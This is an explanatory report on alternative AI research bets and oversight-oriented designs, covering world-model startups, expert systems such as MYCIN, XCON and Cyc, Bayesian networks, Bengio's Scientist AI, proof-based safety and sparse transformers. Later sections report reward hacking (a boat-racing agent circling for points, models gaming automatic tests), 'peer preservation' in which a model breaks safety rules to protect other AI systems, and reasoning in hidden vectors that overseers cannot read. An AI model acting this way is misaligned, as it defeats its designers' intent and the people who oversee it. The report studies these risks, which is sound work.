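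More world-model companies have followed, as AMI's chief executive predicted. Odyssey raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Its chief executive, Oliver Cameron, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's 2019 language model. Catching up will take much more data, and startups are already paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The Information reports that two newer companies have also talked to investors. Dream Labs, whose founder worked on robots at Nvidia, is seeking tens of millions of dollars, and One World AI is seeking $100 million.

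### Ineffable Intelligence and learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research from 2013 until early 2026, thinks human data limits what AI can discover. In a 2025 paper, he and Rich Sutton argued that a system trained to please human judges can't find strategies the judges fail to appreciate. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is building what he calls a "superlearner", with no human data and no pretraining, according to two of its investors, Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

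A standard way to learn from experience is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how well things will go from each situation $s$. When an action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, the agent makes the update

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,[\,r+V(s')-V(s)\,].$$

Suppose a game-playing agent estimates its chance of winning at 50%, makes a move, and then estimates it at 70%. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. Over millions of games, the effects of wins and losses spread back through earlier positions to the opening moves.

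Huang and Lin's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver's team at DeepMind trained to play Go entirely by playing against itself. Its Elo rating (the scale used for chess players) passed 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A lead of 1,300 points implies an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-1300/400}}\approx 0.9994,$$

so the older program would win about one game in 1,800. But dropping human data accounts for only a small part of the gain. The team's 2017 paper in Nature also rated a program with nearly the same design as AlphaGo Zero that did start from human games, and it reached 4,858. AlphaGo Zero still beat that program in 89 games out of 100.

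Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can simulate it perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games against itself. An AI system can't practise running a hospital that way. For harder problems, Silver's own teams used human data. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, first imitated human players, and AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, started from a pretrained language model.

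Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, the largest seed round ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). It has no product, so the case for it rests on the founders' earlier work. Sequoia Capital, which co-led the round, had already invested in OpenAI, so investing in Ineffable doesn't mean it expects language models to fail. An early sign of success would be one agent that learns several unrelated skills from scratch, each faster than the last. The final goal, as Huang and Lin imagine it, is a machine that rediscovers language and derives the laws of physics.

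In July 2026, Sutton left Keen, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Oak Lab wants to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder argue that the world is far too complex for any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning after its release. Sutton therefore disagrees with Silver, whose agent is supposed to learn in "a world built to teach it".

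Neural networks that keep learning tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones, and after long training they also become worse at learning. In 2024, Sutton's group published a method that remedies the second problem by regularly resetting a few of the units that contribute least. Sutton believes the ideas behind it can fix the forgetting too.

### Unreasonable Labs and symbolic procedures

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a very dense net. He says that more data and weights make the mesh finer, but it always has holes. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a symbolic procedure that works on a graph of concepts.

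In a simple graph of this kind, each node is a concept, such as "butterfly wing" or "overlapping scales", and each link is a relation, such as "has" or "bends without tearing". A program can follow the links, find a pattern that two distant fields share, and add a new node for it. People can read the graph, and it can keep changing after training, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed. Cao thinks people come up with new concepts in much the same way.

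Unreasonable raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to develop a platform for scientific hypotheses and experiment designs. In an early demonstration, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the platform proposed a layered lattice with scales like a butterfly's wing. The company says it worked. But when two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so the idea was probably in the training data.

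Cao's doubt that language models alone can produce truly new ideas has become hard to maintain. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that had stood since 1969. But AlphaEvolve combines language models with a program that runs and scores each proposal, so it also supports Cao's view that language models do better when paired with a rigorous procedure. Unreasonable could test whether Cao's symbolic procedure adds something by giving one language model the same problems with and without it, and having an independent laboratory build the proposed solutions.

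Thore Graepel, another of AlphaGo's creators, launched the London company Metis Reasoning in October 2026. A co-founder makes a related complaint about language models, saying that the arguments they produce "basically can't be trusted" (Constantin, 2026, *Metis Reasoning*). Metis is reportedly raising a large funding round (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*).

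### How different are these companies?

| Company | What its system learns from | Main technology | Round in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Video and records of actions | Neural networks | $1.03 billion |
| World Labs | Images and 3D scenes | Neural networks | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Its own trial and error | Neural networks | $1.1 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | Text, through a language model | A language model and a graph of concepts | $13.5 million |

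These companies add more to the range of approaches than to the range of architectures. Video, trial and error, and text are very different things to learn from, and a system that learns from one may succeed where the others fail. But the encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are both transformers, and Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Ineffable will train its superlearner on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, rented from Google. If deep learning has a basic flaw, most of the money now going to alternatives is funding systems that share it.

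These startups may have attracted funding partly because they use the same chips and software as the language-model companies, so an investor can picture a company like AMI growing the way OpenAI did. The exceptions are small. Oak Lab is aiming for 20 watts, which would rule out today's data centres. Extropic is designing chips specially for world models, and is backed by Kindred Ventures, which has also invested in Overworld.

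AMI, World Labs and Ineffable together raised about 230 times as much as Unreasonable. Investors copying one another could explain some of that gap, but so could the founders' reputations. Unreasonable also needs less money because it can build on language models that other companies have already paid to train, so $13.5 million may be enough for a fair first test of its approach. There would be stronger evidence of neglect if a neurosymbolic company did well in such a test and still couldn't raise the money for a bigger one.

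## Whether older, more readable methods were dropped too early

Very little private money now goes to symbolic AI or Bayesian networks, although critics of narrowing often describe both as easier to oversee than neural networks. In most cases, serious faults in these methods came to light before funders left. Small systems were readable and often accurate, but large ones became hard to maintain or slow to run. If funders left a method before anyone had found such faults, the field may have lost something valuable.

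### What MYCIN could explain

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the microbe. It used several hundred rules from specialists. Under Rule 037, for example, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that a microbe belongs to a family of mostly gut bacteria if it is rod-shaped, has a negative Gram stain (a dye test), can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

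The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a rough measure of belief that runs up to 1. MYCIN multiplied it by the certainty of the rule's weakest condition. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation in which the program's certainty about the oxygen was only 0.8, so the rule's conclusion would get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

When MYCIN displayed a question about whether the infection began in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed Rule 037 in English and marked the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed Rule 037's conclusion. The doctor could also type HOW to find out where a fact came from. For whether the organism could grow in oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 027, and for the Gram stain it reported that the doctor had supplied the result. These answers came from the program's record of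 the rules it had used, so they matched its computation. We can't assume the same of the explanations a language model generates.

When Clancey tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules, he found that the program's explanations covered the steps but not the medical reasons behind them (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, 1983). One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken teeth, but nobody had put that into the program, so a doctor who typed WHY would not see it. A doctor who doesn't know the reason can't judge when to make an exception. MYCIN also tried competing rules in the order its builders had entered them, so there was often no medical reason for asking one question before another.

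MYCIN gave good advice, at least on written cases. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one for each case came from a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable microbe |
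|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| The patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| A medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The best of the five specialists scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the trial is better evidence that MYCIN matched specialists than that it beat them. The patients' own doctors did as well as MYCIN on two of the three measures, but partly by prescribing more drugs. In six of the ten cases, they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use, and Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible.

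### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) chose their computers' parts from a wide range, and their orders often included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote XCON, a rule-based program that corrected each order and worked out where every part should go. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

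XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980 and 2,500 four years later. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit), an account from inside DEC, calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. The engineers who first took over XCON needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, so DEC began to train maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 the program had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change.

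An engineer could still read any single rule, but the way the rules affected one another was hard to follow. Suppose one rule puts a disk controller in the next free slot, and an engineer adds another that reserves the same slot for a new network card. Both rules look sensible, but the result depends on which one runs first. A set of 750 rules has about 281,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but the maintainers have to find the ones that do.

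Wright (1993) described this upkeep as the most serious drawback of XCON's rules. But DEC designed a new rule language and began rewriting XCON in it, so the company clearly thought the program was worth keeping. Much of the upkeep came from changes to DEC's products, which would have caused trouble for any method. An engineer could write a rule for a part on the day DEC released it, whereas a neural network would have had no past orders for that part to learn from.

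### What a person can check in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network avoids some of these clashes because the laws of probability determine how its numbers combine. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of a flat battery and, independently, a 5% chance of an empty tank. Either fault stops the engine from starting, and a car with neither fails to start 2% of the time. If the engine doesn't start, the chance that the battery is flat is

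$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times(0.05+0.95\times0.02)}\approx 62\%.$$

The chance of an empty tank is 31%. If the driver finds the tank empty, the chance of a flat battery falls back to 10%, because the empty tank explains the failure. The lights are dark with 90% of flat batteries and 2% of good ones. If the driver instead sees that they are dark, the chance of a flat battery rises to 99% and the chance of an empty tank falls to 6%. A rule-based program would need separate rules for these cases.

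A mechanic can check every number in this network and change any that look wrong. If the car is a taxi whose driver often lets the tank run low, the mechanic might raise the chance of an empty tank from 5% to 20%. After a failed start the tank then becomes the main suspect, at 68%, and the battery drops to 34%. (The two add up to more than 100% because both faults can occur together.)

Larger networks can stay readable in this sense. With 40 yes-or-no variables there are more than a trillion possible combinations, but if each variable depends directly on at most three others, the builder has to supply no more than 320 numbers. Calculating an exact answer is much harder. The usual programs remove one variable at a time and store the results in tables. The tables stay small if the network branches like a tree, but when many causes share many symptoms, the program has to consider many variables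 together. A table for 30 of them has about a billion entries, and each further variable doubles it. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also provide fast solutions to a huge range of problems that have no known fast method.

Researchers get round this by approximating. A program can simulate thousands of cars, keep those that match the symptoms and count how many have flat batteries. This often works well, though rare combinations of symptoms need many simulations. A person can still read the assumptions but can no longer follow each step to the answer. Bayesian networks of this kind also need variables that mean something to people, such as the parts of a car. They are hard to build for images, because nobody can write down how each of a million pixels depends on the others.

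### Cyc's four decades

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked. Koch and Peterson retell a story about a medical program that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system, because nobody had programmed in the fact that men can't get such diseases. Cyc's staff tried to write down all such facts in formal logic.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how the staff decided what to include. They looked at ordinary sentences for knowledge the writer took for granted. If someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet, readers know that the head is the horse's, because barns don't have heads. The staff then recorded each fact as generally as they could, in this case that animals have heads. Telling 10,000 kinds of living thing apart could have taken around 100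 million separate rules. They instead wrote one rule that treats any two biological groups as separate unless one belongs to the other.

Building Cyc took 2,000 person-years. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the essayist Yuxi Liu's estimate that the work produced about 30 million statements and cost $200 million. That is roughly eight minutes of work per statement. By that estimate, Cyc cost about a fifth as much over forty years as AMI Labs raised in a single round in March 2026. Military and intelligence agencies paid for much of the work before Cyc's owner, Cycorp, turned to commercial customers.

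Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact, and it has had some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that found a possible case of insider dealing. The program concluded that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. But Cyc never started to learn for itself by reading and running experiments, which Lenat had expected it to do once it had enough common sense.

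Some older methods were also slow. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) found that programs reasoning from first principles were usually too slow for large practical tasks. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle answer any question, but Lenat noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. His team quietly switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster. Cyc relies instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one that balances chemical equations.

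Meanwhile, language models learned much of this common sense from text. Sentences like the one about the horse make up a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge, and in 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a language model with some extra training got 90% of them right. The model could not show its reasoning as Cyc can, but nobody had to write common-sense facts into it by hand.

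Cyc is only one project, though, and an unusual one. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus calls it "unwieldy in its implementation" and thinks its biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) likewise suggests that secrecy may explain Cyc's lukewarm reception. Outsiders could not easily test Cyc, repair it or borrow its best parts, whereas many independent groups tried different neural networks and published what worked. Cyc also had one leader for almost its whole life and depended on people entering knowledge by hand. A symbolic project that was open, or that learned more of its rules from data, might have done better.

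More money alone probably would not have saved Cyc. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and managers had more layers to deal with.

### Readable models for tables of data

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in Nature Machine Intelligence that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. A separate explanation can't match the opaque model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, a judge or doctor can't tell whether the case at hand is in the other 10%.

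Rudin disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data (tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure). Many models often score almost equally well on the same table, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. Finding that simple model can take a lot of computing, which may be why people assume it doesn't exist.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person has more than three previous offences, is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences. This model was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Florida. But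 both are right only about two thirds of the time, so the example may mostly show that future arrests are hard to predict.

A 1990s study of pneumonia patients is better evidence. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than a simpler statistical model, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because a readable program trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so those patients did well, and a hospital that treated them as low-risk could have killed some of them. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could find and remove all such patterns from it.

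In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few for pairs of factors. A doctor can look at the asthma curve and correct it. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. Readable methods had been less accurate in the 1990s, so further research improved them.

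Newer comparisons are mixed. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested readable additive models against standard machine learning methods on 20 tables and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The same year, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it beat a combination of the best earlier methods in a few seconds, even though that combination had been tuned for four hours. A readable model may still come close on a given table, but the best opaque models have improved since Rudin wrote.

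Her argument doesn't carry over to open-ended language tasks. A table for predicting pneumonia deaths might have a few dozen columns and one outcome to predict. A request of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, could take about 10<sup>94</sup> forms, and the answer might be a poem or a computer program. A token doesn't have a fixed effect the way a high fever does, because its meaning depends on the tokens around it. A short list of rules can't cover all these cases, and a long one would have the same problems as XCON and Cyc. Some researchers are instead trying to make language models more readable.

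### Whether the money left too early

| Method | When limits became clear | When money or attention moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | By the mid-1980s | From the late 1980s |
| Bayesian networks | 1990, for exact inference | After 2012 |
| Cyc | By the late 1980s, for general reasoning | It kept its funding |
| Readable models for tables | No general loss of accuracy so far | Still in wide use |

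Funders of expert systems had plenty of warning. Koch and Peterson note that in 1984 Roger Schank, a leading language researcher, and Marvin Minsky told the public that the technology was 15 years old and had limited intelligence. Technical faults were not the only reason expert systems collapsed, since cheaper personal computers also drew customers away. Researchers kept using Bayesian networks for more than twenty years after Cooper's proof. Deep learning's success with images and speech then drew attention away from them.

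Readable models for tabular data are the most plausible case of neglect, because deep learning attracted far more research although it had not been shown to be much more accurate on such data. But these models were never abandoned, and many American lenders still use simple scoring formulas, partly because they have to give reasons when they refuse credit.

Abandoning a method after its limits appear can still be a mistake. Neural networks were so hard to train that they looked finished in the late 1960s and again in the early 2000s, but both times the obstacle was temporary. In a 2017 interview that Klinger and colleagues quote, Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds Bayesian models of human thinking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he looks to the history of backpropagation for inspiration. He hopes his and his students' work will have a similar revival, though he thinks it might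 take another couple of decades.

Neural networks recovered because what they lacked, mainly data and computing power, became cheap. Symbolic AI has mostly lacked a fast way to write down knowledge, and language models may now provide one. If a model drafted Cyc's 30 million statements and a person spent ten seconds checking each, the checking would take about 40 person-years, compared with the 2,000 originally spent on Cyc. Lenat and Marcus also suggest that language models and logic systems could be used to check each other's conclusions. But faster writing would not solve XCON's problem, because somebody would still have to work out how millions of statements interact, and checking each one for ten seconds would not show that.

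## Which newer designs would be easier or harder to oversee

Several research groups are trying to make powerful AI easier to oversee by changing what it learns or how its parts connect. Some of their designs would let people understand more of a system's reasoning, while others would limit what a system can do even if nobody understands it. None of these designs yet rivals a leading language model. Some other designs, aimed at better performance, would make oversight harder.

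### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who took part in CIFAR's neural network programme, thinks the main danger comes from AI systems that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting on it. One part would come up with theories, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could consult it, and companies could use it to check what other AI systems were about to do.

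The design starts from the difference between what people write and what is true. Suppose 30% of the cars at a garage have flat batteries. The garage earns commission on new ones, so it writes "flat battery" for 95% of the flat batteries and 60% of the good ones. A model that imitates the garage's notes should write "flat battery" for about 70% of cars. But when the garage has written that note, the chance that the battery really is flat is only

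$$\frac{0.3\times0.95}{0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.6}\approx 40\%.$$

To get the second kind of answer, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes first rewriting the training data. The note is recorded as something the garage wrote, while a voltmeter reading can be recorded as a fact. The network then has to estimate whether the battery was flat. A component called the Explainer suggests other statements that might account for the note, such as that the garage earns a commission, and the network estimates how likely each one is. A person can read these statements alongside the answer.

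The training data are fixed, and nobody rewards the network for what happens after people use its answers, so training should not push it to steer events. Bengio and his co-authors also expect the network to become safer with more computing power, because there is one correct set of probabilities and it would get closer to them.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that wants to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chance of harm with the patch, $p_1$, and without it, $p_0$, and a guardrail would block the patch if

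$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\ge\alpha.$$

If the patch raises the chance of a serious failure from 0.1% to 0.5%, the left side is about 1.6, so a threshold of 1 would stop the patch.

The predictor itself could be dangerous if it kept underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most $C\times R$. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same error, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, one predictor in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would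 make all 10,000 mistakes.

Almost all of that reassurance depends on assuming that the mistakes are independent, which the theorem doesn't require. A predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery would make most of the 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, and such predictors could be closer to one in a hundred. Nobody knows $R$ for a real case. Researchers could show that an estimate is too low by finding dangerous predictors, but confirming an estimate is much harder, because an untrained network almost never predicts as well as a trained one. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or any agent that someone builds on the predictor.

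The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that rewrites the data but doesn't include a finished version. It also acknowledges that a network could contain information that never appears in its written statements. *AI Safety* describes the predictor as one part of a larger system that would still need independent checks.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system without goals could still give dangerous advice. For example, it might tell someone who asked how to cure cancer to build an agent to do it. In April 2026 Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he was extending the design to agents by asking the predictor which actions would probably achieve a user's goal safely. He also thought Scientist AI might turn out more capable than current models. Wiblin doubted this because companies would be investing in it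 if that were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small changes to their current methods. The mathematics came out in July, so the companies' response will partly test his explanation.

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. It will use the money for more researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing centre in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The grant is large for a safety project, but only about a thousandth of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised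 in the first half of 2026. Training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions. LawZero may be able to test the idea more cheaply by reusing most of the data and techniques behind current language models. Because of this reuse, Scientist AI would add more to the range of approaches than to the range of architectures.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Bengio and others, proposes that developers would have to supply a mathematical proof that a system is safe before anyone used it for something above some level of risk. A world model would describe the effects of the system's actions, a specification would define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would check the proof that the system meets the specification.

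Suppose a neural network controls the cooling in a server room. Let $x_t$ be how many degrees the room is from its target, and suppose the world model is

$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 1,$$

where $w_t$ is the effect of outside weather and the computers' changing heat. The specification requires the room to stay within 10 degrees of the target. If it's within 10 degrees now, the next reading can be at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 degrees away, so the room never leaves the range. That covers every possible sequence of weather, and nobody has to understand the network's weights. But if someone props a door open and $w_t$ reaches 2, the room can drift 11 degrees from its target. The proof is still correct, but the world model no longer describes the room.

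Proofs work well for software, where engineers know exactly what the system consists of. In the 2010s, DARPA's HACMS programme used verified software to stop professional hackers from taking over a drone. But the proof for one verified component, the seL4 operating system kernel, took roughly 20 person-years, even though the kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI can now do more of the work of writing proofs, and a simple program can check the result.

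Defining the specification is the hardest part. Bengio and colleagues, whose guardrail also needs a definition of harm, write that a definition robust enough for a powerful optimiser "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". A program can verify that a chatbot never sends a message to more than 100 people, but to verify that it never misleads anyone, the program would first need a mathematical definition of "misleads".

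Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA first planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, but it has since changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Nora Ammann explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. It also cancelled the second round of its original real-world projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and turned to cybersecurity. Teams could apply for £2 million to £3.5 million each to build verified systems or attack them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's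 *ARIA*.

The change makes sense if powerful AI agents are already widely available, since people need a way to trust the code these agents write. But money that would have gone to specialised AI systems is now spent on making existing systems more useful.

### Planning with explicit objectives

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI would be safer if it checked every action against explicit objectives. A language model's good behaviour comes from training, so an unusual request may get round it. In the design LeCun set out in 2022, the system would predict the results of possible actions with a world model and choose the best plan that stays within its limits. If $\hat s(a)$ is the predicted result of plan $a$, the system would solve

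$$\min_a\ \text{task}(\hat s(a))\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{harm}(\hat s(a))\le \text{limit}.$$

A robot carrying coffee might have an objective to deliver it quickly and a limit on how close its arm can come to people. An engineer could change that limit without retraining the robot's world model, which would make the robot easier to restrict and correct.

However, the limit applies only to what the robot predicts, and searching for the best plan can make the effect of prediction errors much worse. Suppose the robot considers 1,000 plans, and the 200 fastest would each hit someone. If its world model correctly predicts the collision in 99% of those 200, two dangerous plans still look safe. They are also the fastest plans left, so the robot picks one of them and hits someone every time it faces this choice.

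World models also differ in how easily people can inspect their predictions. A renderer predicts the future as images, so a person can look for mistakes. A JEPA predicts only a list of numbers. Researchers can train another network to turn the list into pictures, but that network may add details missing from the prediction. The V-JEPA 2 robot experiments tested how well planning reached a goal, not how well it respected a safety limit, so LeCun's claim about safety still needs a direct test.

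### Networks with readable parts

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the transformer itself easier to understand. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small transformers while forcing almost all of their weights to zero. They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connections, that could do a given task.

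One task was to end a piece of quoted text in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. In the sparse model, one unit detects the opening mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Attention then copies the type to the end of the text. A person can follow the whole process. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, the model did much worse at that task, so it was relying on the circuit.

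A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a person can describe the meaning of many of the remaining weights, far more than in ordinary transformers. Both studies examined fairly simple behaviour in small models. Thousands of readable circuits could still interact in ways that are hard to predict, as XCON's rules did.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. A sparse model that matched one costing $10 million to train would therefore cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Some of the gap arises because chips gain little by skipping zeros, so better hardware could narrow it. Using sparse models to explain existing ones may be less expensive. Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate between the internal numbers of a sparse model and an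 ordinary one, but these early results don't show that the translation would work on a leading model.

Concept bottleneck models describe their input in named concepts before they answer. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built one that graded arthritis from knee X-rays. It first estimated features such as bone spurs, then calculated the grade from those estimates. If it missed a bone spur, a doctor could correct that estimate and get a new grade.

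Chung-En Sun and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024. Their models classified text about as accurately as ordinary ones, and users could change what a model wrote by turning a concept up or down. No list of concepts can cover everything needed to write text, so the text-writing version also had a second channel of unnamed features, which makes the explanation incomplete. The named concepts aren't fully reliable either. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network can encode extra information in the exact values of its concept scores. For example, a score of 0.81 for "polite" might mean something different from 0.82 without a reader noticing.

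### Why models trained on text may be easier to oversee

Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research told the publication Transformer that the success of language models may have been lucky for safety, because training on human writing leaves them "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". A system that learns only from rewards lacks that starting point.

The standard example is a boat-racing game that OpenAI used in 2016. The designers wanted the program to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players. If finishing took two minutes and earned 1,000 points, while each five-second circle earned 50, circling for two minutes would earn 1,200. The program circled because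 that earned more reward, though someone who had read about boat races would have known what the designers meant.

This mistake is funny in a game but could be disastrous in a hospital or a power grid. LeCun's planner could make the same mistake if engineers wrote the wrong objective. Marblestone's argument applies most strongly to companies such as Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to train its system without human data.

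Bengio draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Human writing is full of self-preservation and deceit, and he thinks models learn those too. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation may explain "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems even though this doesn't help with its task. Both views can be right, because a model can understand what people want and still copy their faults. The difference between language models and reward-trained systems is also shrinking. Developers increasingly train language models with rewards for passing automatic tests, and a badly designed test can reward a model for scoring well without doing the intended task, as in the lagoon example.

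### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can check it for signs of a mistake or a harmful plan. The text doesn't always match the computation that produced the answer, but it's far easier to read than billions of weights.

Some newer designs pass hidden vectors, the lists of numbers inside the network, from one reasoning step to the next without turning them into words. This lets each step pass on much more information. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most $\log_2 50{,}000\approx 16$ bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold about 65,000 bits. The network won't use all of that space, but it no longer has to reduce each step to a word. Overseers then have no text to read for those steps and have to work out what the vectors mean. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would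 favor this change because it doesn't measure how easy the reasoning is to oversee.

The table gives a rough judgement of each design compared with today's language models.

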